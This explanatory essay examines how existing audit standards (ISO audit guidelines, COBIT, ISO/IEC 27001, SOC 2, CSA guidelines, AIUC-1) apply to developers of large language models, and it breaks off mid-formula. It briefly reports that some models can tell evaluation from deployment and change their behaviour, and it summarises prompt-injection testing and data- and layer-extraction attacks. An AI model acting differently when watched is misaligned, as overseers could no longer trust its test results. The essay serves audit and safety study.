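# Auditing the companies that develop large language models: which existing standards apply and where they fall short

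## Background: what is audited, and why training makes a difference

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or commands by continuing the input it receives. It gains its abilities from training on a very large body of writing. Developers are the organisations that train these models and distribute them as downloads or online services. Audits of developers are becoming common. Business customers ask for certificates, some companies commission outside reviews, and legislators have begun to require audits. An audit is a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an organisation or a system, judging that evidence against criteria and reporting the result. Its purpose is to give assurance, meaning justified confidence, to people who cannot check for themselves.

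Most of the procedures auditors use on developers come from older families of standards. IT governance covers how a company's board and managers direct and control its use of information technology, including security. Management-system standards set out the policies, roles, processes and reviews an organisation uses to pursue a stated objective such as quality or security. Systems engineering, the discipline behind aircraft and other complex machines, breaks a system's requirements into requirements for its parts and demands evidence that each part meets them. These standards were developed for things that people describe in writing before building them, but a language model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes most of that behaviour down in advance. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) reviewed which existing audit methods carry over to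 such models and proposed a scheme for combining them with new ones.

### The parts and kinds of an audit

The general vocabulary of auditing comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the auditor is the person who conducts the audit, and the auditee is the organisation, or the part of it, being audited. The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence, and they may come from a standard, a law, a contract or the company's own policies. Evidence consists of verifiable records, statements of fact or other information relevant to the criteria. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, each of which is a conformity or a nonconformity. The auditor then draws a conclusion from all the findings and includes it in the report.

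Suppose a developer's policy requires a safety committee to approve every new model before release. This requirement is a control, meaning a measure that the organisation operates to reduce a risk and that leaves evidence. An auditor can check it without using the model, by asking for a list of last year's releases, picking several, and checking that each has an approval dated before the release. A release without one is a nonconformity.

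According to the ISO guidelines, audit evidence generally comes from samples because time and resources are limited, and the choice of sample affects how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Auditors who work separately are also expected to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Approval records are well suited to both sampling and consistent conclusions, because the auditor knows how many releases there were and two auditors will read the same signature in the same way. ISO wrote the guidelines for audits of management systems and allows their use for other audits only with special attention to the competence those audits need. Mökander and colleagues allow a broader range of audit subjects: an organisation, a process, an AI system or any combination of these.

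A compliance audit compares the auditee with existing requirements, as in the approval example. In a risk audit, auditors examine how a system works and what could go wrong with it, without working from a fixed list. For example, they might investigate what a new model could help a malicious user to do, which no checklist can tell them. Mökander and colleagues thought compliance audits unlikely to suffice for language models, for two reasons. In 2023 there were hardly any standards for such models to comply with, and a model that people adapt to many uses does not fit the rules of any one sector. The second reason still holds, but the first has weakened because ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for certifying how an organisation manages AI, and several laws have since supplied criteria.

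Audits also differ in who performs them. ISO distinguishes first-party audits, which an organisation carries out on itself, from second-party audits by customers or others with an interest in it, and from third-party audits by independent certifiers or authorities. A third-party audit can lead to certification that a management system or product meets a standard. First-party audits are internal, and the other two kinds are external. Internal auditors can see documents and talk to colleagues freely, but they may collude with the people they examine, and managers can ignore advice that threatens the business. External auditors are more independent but have less access. Mökander and colleagues consider the weaknesses of internal audits especially serious where capabilities grow fast and competition is strong, as is the case for developers of language models, so they call for external audits.

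### How a conventional program comes to behave as it does

Software engineers have a standard picture of how a program should be developed, and most technical auditing follows it. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes this picture in terms of a world and a machine. In the world, people have a need, and someone writes a requirement to represent it. The machine side consists of a specification of the system, then specifications of its components, then code. An auditor or tester can check whether the system specification accurately reflects the requirement, whether each component's code meets its own specification, whether the assembled system meets the system specification, and whether the system serves the original need.

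Engineers often draw the process as a V. They break requirements into increasingly specific ones down the left arm, then put the components together up the right arm, testing at every level against the requirements on the opposite side. The system has traceability if they also keep records that link each requirement, in both directions, to the design, code and test that fulfil it. An auditor can then trace any requirement to the code that implements it, or any piece of code to the requirement that justifies it.

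Shaw's lecture is largely about how far real projects fall short of this picture. She retells a case that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson described some forty years ago. A computer that ran a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers thought they meant values in the software, such as the setting of the valve that admitted the catalyst. When a fault occurred just after the valve had opened, the program left the valve as it was, as the programmers had intended, and the reactor overheated.

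In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its last code release in February, and the July update changed only data. An audit of how CrowdStrike released code could therefore have found nothing wrong.

Conventional software and language models therefore differ partly in degree. Written specifications are often incomplete, they change, and they leave out what everyone involved took for granted. Yet in both cases people could point to the sentence or the file at fault, and CrowdStrike's engineers found theirs within hours. Shaw also holds that the uncertainty of language models differs in kind from the uncertainty engineers know from physical devices and variable inputs. A model's results rest on statistical prediction, which can support only probabilistic assurances. She cites the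 safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks the V model for this reason.

### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages that overlap in practice. They begin by collecting text and other material, much of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and filtering out some of the harmful content. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Before training, the weights hold no knowledge of language.

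In pre-training, the longest stage, the network works through billions or trillions of examples. Its core task, as Mökander and colleagues put it, is to produce the most likely continuation of a text. Whenever a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does slightly better on similar text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers write the code for the network and for adjusting its weights, but the features that the network comes to use, such as word associations or the marks of a poetic style, emerge from the optimisation. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular disposition to help anyone or to decline requests.

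Further training turns that base model into something a company can sell. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training procedure rewards some and penalises others. The rewards can come from people's judgements of the answers or from automatic checks in fields like mathematics and programming, where results can be verified. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, so some of the first model's behaviour may come from the second.

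Developers usually alternate between such training and tests until they are satisfied with the results. They do have specifications, in the sense of written aims for how the model should behave. These aims guide the training, and the tests show how closely the model meets them, but no programmer translates the aims into instructions. The developer then builds the model into a product, with a chat window, web access and perhaps filters for harmful content, and keeps updating it after release, often by more fine-tuning.

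### A written rule and a trained behaviour

One rule in ordinary computer security is to lock an account after five wrong passwords. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a more general version, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *AC-7*. It requires an organisation to limit consecutive failed logons within a set period and to respond automatically when the limit is exceeded, for instance by locking the account for a set time or until an administrator releases it. NIST leaves the numbers for the organisation to set. Tarleton State University's *AC-7* sets them at ten attempts and a lock of at least 15 minutes.

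An auditor can inspect this behaviour. A setting holds the limit, and a piece of code counts failures and compares the count with that limit. Somebody in charge of security chose the limit, a programmer wrote the comparison, and there will normally be a record of both. For security requirements of this type, NIST publishes a list of statements under each requirement, which assessors must find true or false. They can do so by examining documents and settings, interviewing the responsible staff, or testing the mechanism.

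An auditor can test this lockout rule in a minute or two. Four wrong passwords followed by the right one should open the account, and after five wrong ones even the right password should fail. A phone app may use a different login route, or one server may still run an old setting, but the auditor can list the routes and servers and check each one. Because the same code runs for every user, a few trials support a conclusion about all accounts.

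Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but no single line of code contains this behaviour. The weights jointly produce it, along with everything else the model does, and anyone who opens the file sees numbers. In a finished product, a separate filter may do some of the refusing, but a person who downloads the weights can run the model without that filter.

It is just as hard to say who wrote the refusal. People at the company wrote sample answers, instructions for those who judge outputs, and a policy on what counts as dangerous. None of these texts runs when a user types a question, because training converted them, along with all the earlier material, into weights. The refusal is a trained property, a feature of behaviour that results from learning and that no one wrote into the system as an instruction. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares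 aviation certification with AI governance, explains what this means for traceability: the training process and the weights take the place of the source code, and the requirements document specifies neither.

A tester can estimate how often the model refuses dangerous requests by sending it some and counting the refusals. This gives a rate with a margin of error, whereas the audit of the password rule gave a yes or a no. Suppose the tester draws *n* requests at random from all the dangerous requests that users send, and the model refuses every one. The highest failure rate *p* compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After a thousand refusals in a row, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%. On a service that receives a million dangerous requests, up to 3,000 of them could get a harmful answer.

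Even this figure makes the test look more reliable than it is, because it assumes a random draw. People who want a harmful answer rephrase their request, switch languages or spread it over a long conversation until something works, and no one has a list of all the variants to sample from. The tester must also use judgement to decide what counts as dangerous. A model that refused every request would pass, so a second test has to measure how often it refuses harmless ones. Test conditions may also differ from real use. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. Two competent auditors with different sets of requests may well report different rates, which is a problem because auditors are expected to reach similar conclusions in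 similar circumstances.

Evaluators of security products have run into the same obstacle. *SoK* (2026) examines the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory checks a product against written security claims. A claim is a list, for example of the encryption methods, versions and key sizes that a product supports, and the tester checks each entry. *SoK* describes the behaviour of a machine-learning component as "a learned function, not a list". The component's version changes whenever the weights change, and people discover its characteristic failures instead of specifying them beforehand. *SoK* leaves open what a requirement for such a component should assert. Its example is a classifier, a program that only sorts inputs into categories, so the difficulty comes from the learning and not from the wide range of things a language model can do.

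### The three-layered proposal

Mökander and colleagues divide auditing into three layers. The table shows their scheme, with levels of access adopted from earlier work by Koshiyama and colleagues.

| Layer | Subject | What the auditor examines | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The developer | Procedures, incentives, responsibilities, management systems | Highest: premises, staff, documents, training data |
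| Model audit | The trained model, before release | Capabilities and limits, for example performance, robustness, truthfulness, and how easily outsiders can extract training data | Middle: the model itself, its parameters and training objectives |
| Application audit | A product built on the model | Whether its purpose is legal and suits the model, and how it affects people over time | Lowest: inputs and outputs, published information |

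The audits at each layer are supposed to inform the others. A model audit documents the model's limits, and the auditor of an application checks whether its builders took them into account. Records of application failures go back to the developer, and a governance audit checks that the developer has a way to receive and use them. According to the proposal, auditing applications alone would not be enough, even if only applications do harm, because some risks, such as those from the way a developer obtained its training data, are best dealt with at their origin, and responsibility at one stage does not cancel responsibility at another.

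A governance audit has three tasks. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) restates them almost unchanged for systems that also generate images and sound. The first task is to review the adequacy of the developer's governance structures, including whether development follows best practice and whether the quality management system can catch risks specific to large language models. Companies have their own quality experts, but confirmation bias may keep them from seeing critical flaws.

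The auditor also has to create an audit trail, a record of how the model got its capabilities. It covers the model's intended purpose, the design choices, the training data, and how the developer trained and tested the model. Much of this can go into documents that developers already publish in some form, such as model cards, which summarise a model's uses and limits, and datasheets, which do the same for a dataset. The trail makes later checks against legal requirements easier, and having to justify a choice in writing tends to reveal its trade-offs.

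The remaining task is to map roles and responsibilities, so that it is clear who answers for a failure. The proposal cites a study of commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph and were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved the systems after the study was published, which suggests that the fault lay in poor risk management and not in a limit of the technology. The example supports the point about management, but it also shows the value of testing products, since outside researchers found the defect that way and not by examining how the companies assigned responsibilities.

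For these tasks the auditor needs the highest level of access, including knowledge of how and why the developer built the model. This requires confidentiality agreements and effort from both sides. Mökander and his co-authors respond that IT auditors routinely have such access, and that a governance audit should also cover safeguards around high-risk projects that a company may prefer not to discuss in public. The full report goes to the developer's managers and directors and is usually not published. Regulators and the companies that build on the model may receive separate reports. The public is least able to check for itself and mostly has to rely on the fact that an audit took place.

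The scheme rests on seven claims about how to audit language models. Three concern applying existing methods to these models. The first is that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance. The second is that technology audits, which examine the system rather than the organisation, need substantial changes. The third is that auditors must add continuous monitoring after release, because most existing procedures are snapshot audits, which describe a system at one date. The other four claims concern the scheme's design: audits should be external, developers should cooperate actively, governance and technology audits should be combined, and model audits have a key part in finding and communicating a model's limits.

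Mökander and colleagues give two arguments against snapshot audits: language models display emergent capabilities, which are unplanned abilities that appear as models grow, and some models go on learning from new data. The second argument is weaker because, according to a footnote in their paper, a model no longer changes with use once its developer has fixed its weights. A snapshot of a fixed model therefore stays accurate for that model, although users may still find things the audit missed. It goes out of date when the developer updates the model, which happens often.

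The paper's central claim is that existing best practices in governance auditing "appear applicable to organisations designing or deploying LLMs", but that technology audits "will require significant modifications" before they can identify and assess the risks of such models. The main reason it gives for these modifications is the models' breadth of use. Technology audits were developed for systems with one function in a well-defined setting, such as software that analyses radiology images or detects corporate fraud, and a language model has no single function to audit. The study of the Common Criteria adds that learned behaviour is hard to specify even in a narrow component, a separate problem that language models also have.

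Governance is the more comfortable half for developers and auditors, because a developer has a board, managers, budgets and release procedures like any other company, and auditors know how to examine those. But many governance procedures are meaningful only in relation to a specification of the product. An auditor can confirm that the developer of a model planned its safety tests, ran them, and had a named manager sign off the results, but judging how well those tests predict the model's behaviour requires examining the model itself. If the tests are weak, a governance audit may find every step in order and still give little assurance about the model people use.

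By the proposal's own account, governance audits directly address only two of six areas of risk from earlier research, namely malicious use and leaks of private or sensitive information. They address most of the others, including discrimination and misinformation, indirectly, by making a model's purpose and limits better known. Model audits are supposed to fill the gap, but they depend on whether a test of a quality such as truthfulness actually measures it. Researchers call this problem construct validity, and according to the paper it may be impossible to solve completely. The paper adds that some harms, such as translators and copywriters losing work, are not defects in the technology and need a political response.

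The paper also leaves open who should do the auditing. Private firms that the developer chooses and pays have a motive to stay on good terms with it, while a government agency would audit more uniformly but more slowly, and might hold back innovation. Auditors are supposed to be independent of the developer but also work closely with it, which the paper acknowledges raises doubts about their independence. Governance audits are also practical only while few organisations have the means to train large models.

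Mökander and colleagues judged governance auditing favourably based on a literature review and an analogy with the audits that IT departments have long undergone. They did not apply a particular standard to a particular developer. The analogy is closest for COBIT, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, the frameworks that IT and security auditors already use every day.

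## COBIT, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2: IT governance and security audits applied to model developers

Before they buy access to a language model, businesses often ask the developer for evidence of its security. The developer usually provides a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or a SOC 2 report, in which accountants give an opinion on a company's controls. Companies use COBIT, a framework for governing all of their IT, more to manage and assess themselves than to give customers evidence.

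### COBIT: objectives and capability levels

ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors and managers, publishes COBIT. The current version, COBIT 2019, divides the work of running IT into 40 objectives, each with a process, activities and responsible roles. Five are governance objectives that belong to the board, and the other 35 belong to management. The board evaluates options, directs the managers and monitors the results. The same three tasks form the core of ISO/IEC 38500, a short international standard of principles for governing bodies.

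| Domain | Objectives | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate, Direct and Monitor (governance) | 5 | Ensured risk optimisation |
| Align, Plan and Organise | 14 | Managed risk |
| Build, Acquire and Implement | 11 | Managed IT changes |
| Deliver, Service and Support | 6 | Managed security services |
| Monitor, Evaluate and Assess | 4 | Managed assurance |

An assessor rates the capability of each process from 0 to 5. At level 0, the company lacks basic capability. At level 1, people more or less get the job done, but they work by intuition and leave out some activities. At level 2, they carry out a basic but complete set of activities. At level 3, the process follows a company-wide definition. At level 4, managers also measure its performance quantitatively, and at level 5 they use those measurements to keep improving it.

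Suppose an assessor rates the capability of a developer's risk management process. At level 2, somebody keeps a list of what could go wrong with each model and reviews it. At level 4, managers might also track what share of those risks received an owner and a decision within thirty days. The assessor can confirm these practices from records. But the capability level describes only how reliably people carry out the process, so it does not show whether the list omits the risks that matter most or rests on poor estimates of how likely they are.

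Companies set a target level for each process according to their size, strategy, threats and legal duties, and do not have to reach level 5 in all of them. Two developers can therefore both meet their targets at quite different levels. ISACA certifies people, not companies, and the result of an assessment normally stays inside the company. COBIT also lacks the detail a security auditor needs. Metin, Sevim and Wynn (2025), in *Cybersecurity Strategy Development*, combine it with the ISO/IEC 27000 series because it does not prescribe a cybersecurity strategy.

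### ISO/IEC 27001: risk treatment and controls

Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company builds a management system for information security, which an outside body can certify. The company first decides which sites, teams and systems the management system covers. It then identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, gives each risk an owner, estimates its likelihood and consequences, and compares the result with a threshold the company has set itself.

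The next step is risk treatment. The company can reduce a risk with controls, avoid it by giving up the activity, share it with an insurer or supplier, or accept it. Once it has chosen its controls, it compares them with the 93 in the standard's Annex A (37 organisational, 8 people, 14 physical and 34 technological) to check that it has not missed any it needs. In a Statement of Applicability, it lists the controls it applies and explains why it left out any others. The risk owners then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

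Theft of a model's weights is an obvious confidentiality risk for a developer, which might treat it with a combination of restricted access, encryption, logging and background checks on staff. An auditor can object if the developer left out a control without good reason, or if a listed control does not operate. The auditor would find it much harder to object to the amount of risk the risk owner accepted.

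An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers only the systems within its stated scope, so a reader has to check the scope first. A developer may certify the platform that serves its customers and leave out the research cluster where it trains models. The standard is also limited to information security. If a model gives dangerous instructions to somebody who asks for them, no information has leaked, nobody has tampered with anything and the service is running, so a developer can complete its risk assessment properly without considering the case.

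### SOC 2: an accountant's opinion

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2. The company writes a description of its system and its controls, and an independent accounting firm examines both. The five categories of trust criteria are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A SOC 2 examination normally includes security, and the company decides which of the others to add.

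The SOC 2 criteria are general. For example, one requires the company to authorise people before giving them access but does not specify how. The company designs its own controls, and the accountant judges whether they are enough. Two developers with clean reports may therefore protect their models in different ways.

A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one date. For example, in the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the accountants gave an opinion on METR's description of its evaluation platform, and on whether its controls were suitably designed, as of 1 August 2025. In a Type II report the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, which is three to twelve months according to Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*. If a policy requires managers to review access rights every quarter, a Type I examination can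 establish that the policy exists and suits its purpose. For a Type II report the accountant asks for the records of the reviews in that period, and notes an exception if any are missing.

A SOC 2 audit results in an attestation, which is an accountant's signed opinion. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains why this is not a certification. Careful customers benefit from the difference, because a Type II report lists the controls, the accountant's tests and the exceptions, while an ISO certificate gives little more than a scope and a date. Companies usually share the report only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

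Software now gathers much of the evidence. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* describes tools that connect to a company's cloud services, collect records automatically and monitor hundreds of technical controls continuously. This reduces the snapshot problem for controls that are settings, such as requiring a second login factor on every account. But in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants warn that vendors who promise faster and cheaper reports put quality and objectivity at risk.

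The category that seems closest to a model's behaviour is processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. But the accountant judges this against the company's own objectives and product specifications. A payment service can specify that it debits the amount on the invoice. A developer could specify that its service returns a complete answer within ten seconds and bills for it correctly, and an accountant could test all of that without considering whether the answer was true.

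### Access to the weights

Access control is well suited to these audits. Suppose a developer keeps the weights of its released models in restricted storage, and its policy allows access only after the head of security has approved a written request. The auditor first needs the population, which is the complete list of items to sample from. To get it, the auditor asks for an export from the storage system of everyone who received access during the year, rather than relying on a list compiled by a manager.

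Suppose a company granted access 120 times. The auditor draws 25 of these grants at random and checks that each has an earlier approval with the right signature and a reason that fits the person's job. If 12 of the 120 grants had no valid approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. A clean sample is therefore fair evidence that fewer than one grant in ten is faulty. An auditor who wants more certainty can check all 120, but nobody could check every request that users might send to a model.

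The auditor can also compare the list of current accounts with the personnel department's list of people who have left, try to open the storage from an account without permission, and check the logs for downloads by anyone outside the approved group. These tests would be the same if the file contained a film or a customer database instead of model weights.

The difficult part of auditing access to model weights is finding all the copies. Developers save intermediate versions during training, make compressed versions that are cheaper to serve, and send copies to data centres and cloud partners. An auditor who samples only from the main storage can find no problems even when a research server holds the same weights with looser permissions.

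An audit of permissions also does not cover what customers can extract through a model's ordinary interface. *From Models to Services*, a review by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (November 2026), covers 120 studies on the security of language models offered as cloud services. In one of them, researchers recovered a layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20 through the customer interface, which at the time returned detailed probabilities for each word. Their access was authorised, so a check of who could open the model's storage would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI and other companies later restricted the features involved. Recovering one layer is far from stealing a whole model, but it means that the risk assessment should cover the design of the interface as well as permissions.

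### Deleted records and memorised data

A similar audit of personal data can produce a clean result that misleads the person it is supposed to protect. Suppose someone finds that a developer holds her name, home address and telephone number, taken from an old web page, and asks the developer to delete them. The developer removes the record from its databases and training text, and closes the request within 30 days.

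ISO/IEC 27001 has a control for deleting information that a company no longer needs, and the SOC 2 criteria cover the disposal of personal information. An auditor testing them samples, say, 40 deletion requests from the year, checks when each was made and completed, and searches the databases for the person's details. If the searches find nothing and the dates are in order, the control has worked.

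But the developer trained its current model before the request arrived. Language models memorise some of their training data, and certain inputs make them reproduce passages word for word. According to the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, memorisation increases with model size and with how often a passage occurs in the data. Researchers have extracted personal information from models after fine-tuning. Training a model to behave as an assistant does not remove the problem, since one attack made ChatGPT emit training data at about 150 times the normal rate. If the old web page had many copies online, a user might still obtain the address by typing the words that came before it.

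The auditor's search of the database was conclusive because a database is indexed, so a record that the search does not find is not there. Model weights cannot be searched this way. A tester can prompt the model with the person's name and the text around the address. If the model produces the address, this shows that the data is still there, but if it does not, a different prompt might succeed. Testing refusals has the same limit, because a model that has answered well every time so far may still give a bad answer.

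Whether the control applies to the weights is also uncertain. A strict auditor might argue that a file contains an address if people can extract it. A developer could reply that the file consists of numbers that no one can match to a person. Unless someone raises the question when the developer sets the scope, the audit will probably cover only databases and backups, because companies have always kept records there.

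An auditor can check for several steps the developer can take in response. The developer can remove duplicates before training, which reduces memorisation, and test for extraction before release. It can filter the product to block known personal details, although a filter does not help once people have downloaded the weights. It can also leave the record out of the next model's training data and withdraw the old model by a fixed date. An audit that included these steps would give the person in the example more assurance than an audit of deletion requests does, but it still could not confirm that her address is gone from the model in use.

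### The 2024 comparison of four frameworks

*From COBIT to ISO 42001* (McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to rate these frameworks for language models. It compares COBIT 2019, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 (the newer standard for managing AI) and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (a voluntary catalogue of security outcomes). The paper focuses mainly on companies that adopt language models for security work, so its results apply only partly to developers.

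The researchers chose seven areas, including process automation, data protection, incident response and staff training. For each area, they assessed whether a framework accommodates the useful capabilities of language models, covers the risks, and fits the European Union's AI Act. They graded each answer as a pass or a fail. The table gives the published totals, with a count of the individual passes in brackets where the two differ.

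| Framework | Opportunities | Risks | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | 5 of 7 (4) | 2 of 7 (1) | 2 of 7 |
| COBIT 2019 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 (3) |

All four frameworks had low scores for risk. The gap McIntosh and colleagues found in all of them was a lack of adequate controls for hallucination, meaning output that sounds plausible but is false. They recommended confidence scores, human checks of output, bias tests and more openness about training data. They also warned that adopting any of the frameworks unchanged could give companies a "false sense of security".

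That warning was sound, but the ratings are weak evidence. Many of the failures under risk mean only that the framework's text does not mention a problem specific to language models. Under the AI Act, COBIT passed in six areas because of general objectives that do not mention AI either. Pass-or-fail scoring also gives the same rating to a framework that nearly covers an area and one that ignores it, a simplification the paper acknowledges.

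The procedure for checking the ratings has a more basic problem. The researchers made their own assessment, then gave it to GPT-4 and Claude with passages from the frameworks and their supporting evidence, and asked whether it was valid. If either model disagreed, they restarted the analysis, using clearer evidence if the objection appeared to rest on a hallucination. The assessment went to two human experts only after both models agreed.

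The two models were therefore reviewing a conclusion they had already seen, and because the process could end only in agreement, their agreement is weak evidence that the conclusion is right. Independent raters would have scored the frameworks without seeing the researchers' answers, and the paper would have reported how often they differed. The two models had also learned from largely similar text, so they may share errors.

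Some mistakes survived the checks or entered after them. Three of the twelve totals do not match the number of passes they are meant to count. The text praises ISO/IEC 42001 in an area where the table gives it a fail. The text also credits NIST's framework with the most comprehensive set of opportunities, although it scored lowest on opportunities. The control numbers the paper cites for the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 follow the numbering of the superseded 2013 edition.

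The study is now mainly of historical interest. It judged ISO/IEC 42001 from its text alone, a few months after the standard was published, and accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, according to *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models. The AICPA has begun to revise SOC 2. Its draft of October 2026, which Umesh summarises, adds points on AI governance, model monitoring, manipulation through prompts, poisoned data and the management of training data. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for the system description, as O'Bannon reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

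In the current criteria, points of focus are examples of what a good control might address, and an accountant does not have to find all of them. If the new points have the same status, an accountant will have more reason to ask a developer how it monitors its models, but will still have no figure that separates good monitoring from bad. Researchers continue to find such gaps. Jakobs, Haufe and colleagues argue in *Adapting Cybersecurity Governance Frameworks to Manage Risks in Generative AI Systems* that the risks of generative AI exceed the scope of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 27001, and they propose a minimal set of extra controls. Bhaladhare (2026) finds in *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* that even the standards written for AI lack testable controls.

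### The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditing developers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has gone furthest in turning general security controls into instructions for auditing a developer. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, published in June 2026, lists steps for the auditor under each control. "Model provider" is the association's term for a developer.

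Existing audits count as evidence for the control on independent assessment. The auditor obtains the developer's SOC 2 Type II report and its ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificates, where they exist, and confirms that their scope includes the training environments, the data pipelines and the systems that serve the model. With this check, the auditor can identify a certificate that covers only the customer platform.

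The control on secure development has the most detailed steps. The auditor interviews the people who lead model development and reads the policies. The auditor then obtains the population, a full inventory of the models that the developer built or changed during the period, and compares it with training job logs and deployment systems. A model in the logs but missing from the inventory would show that the inventory is incomplete. The same comparison would help find the forgotten copies of weights in the access example.

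The auditor picks a representative sample of models from the inventory and confirms that, before releasing each one, the developer completed privacy evaluations, bias assessments and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The auditor also checks that the developer signs the weights cryptographically, tracks versions and validates the files before deployment.

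This is the familiar audit method, applied to a sample of models instead of user accounts or software changes. It establishes that the developer tested every sampled model. The steps in the guidelines set no minimum number of tests or minimum result, and rely on auditors' professional judgement because the technology changes quickly. A developer could produce a record of testing whether it ran fifty easy adversarial prompts before release or paid specialists to attack the model for a month. A competent auditor would notice the difference but would still have to decide how much testing is enough.

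A few of the steps go beyond checking records. For models that can plan and carry out actions, one step requires the auditor to evaluate internal safety mechanisms, such as refusal behaviour. Refusal is a trained property, so evaluating it requires tests on the model and a judgement about what refusal rate is acceptable, but the step provides no tests and no acceptable rate. Another step requires the auditor to confirm that the developer retested a model after correcting a fault. This is useful because fine-tuning can repair one behaviour and damage another.

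### SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint product that adds tests of behaviour to an audit of controls. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, describes it as an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (products in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks). The product is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, explains that it combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and that testers repeat the technical tests every quarter.

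AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact, according to the assessment firm Schellman. Sensiba, another assessment firm, says that an accredited auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must then be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can receive a certificate. Both firms sell this work, and Desai heads Schellman, so their accounts are better evidence of the procedure than of its value.

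One certified product is an agent from the accounting firm KPMG. CFO Dive reports that it underwent more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make it hallucinate or follow hidden instructions, and that KPMG said the tests identified no critical or major vulnerabilities. By the calculation used earlier for refusals, if 900 randomly sampled real uses showed no serious failures, the true rate of serious failure could still be as high as 0.33%. If only 150 of them concerned hidden instructions, the limit for those failures would be 2%. Adversarial tests are harder than ordinary use, which counts in the product's favour, but a determined attacker can try attacks that the tests did not include.

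Retesting mainly adds evidence about behaviour. In a Type II examination, the accountant may find that the developer approved every change, restricted every account and logged every incident, without anyone entering a prompt. A quarterly test can show that an attack that failed against an agent in January works in April, perhaps because of a new model version, a new tool or a change in the maker's instructions to the agent. Testers can also add attacks that were unknown in January, since AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

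The control audit in turn makes the tests more useful. Suppose testers examine an agent on 5 January and again on 5 April. The test results alone cover only those two days. If the auditor can establish from the change records that the maker altered nothing in between, the January result holds for the whole quarter, except for attacks the testers did not try. But if the records contain an update on 10 January, customers used an untested version for almost three months. A sensible rule would be to test after every significant change as well as every quarter.

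This works only if the maker of the agent knows when the model changes. Many makers rent the model from a developer, who can update it without involving them. KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other certificate holders, all known more for their products than for general-purpose models. Testing such a product is an application audit in Mökander and colleagues' three-layered scheme. A developer could have its own coding agent certified, but the result would not apply to another company's product that uses the same model with different instructions and tools.

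Repeated tests can also become less informative over time, because a company that knows the types of scenario can train its product on similar ones. A better score in April may then reflect a safer agent or just that training. The results are more convincing if the testers keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly. Desai is also concerned that customers may mistake a narrow favourable finding for a general endorsement if the assessment leaves out major risks. An independent reader of one of these reports would want to know what the testers left out before looking at the pass rate.

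### Which model answered

All of these tests assume that customers use the model that the testers examined. A customer of an online service sends text and receives text, and cannot see the weights behind it. The company that runs the service might use a compressed version to save money, or a smaller model altogether. Zhou and colleagues call the corresponding requirement service integrity and define it with two conditions that must hold for every input *x*:

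*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε and *c*(*S*, *x*) = π(τ(*x*))

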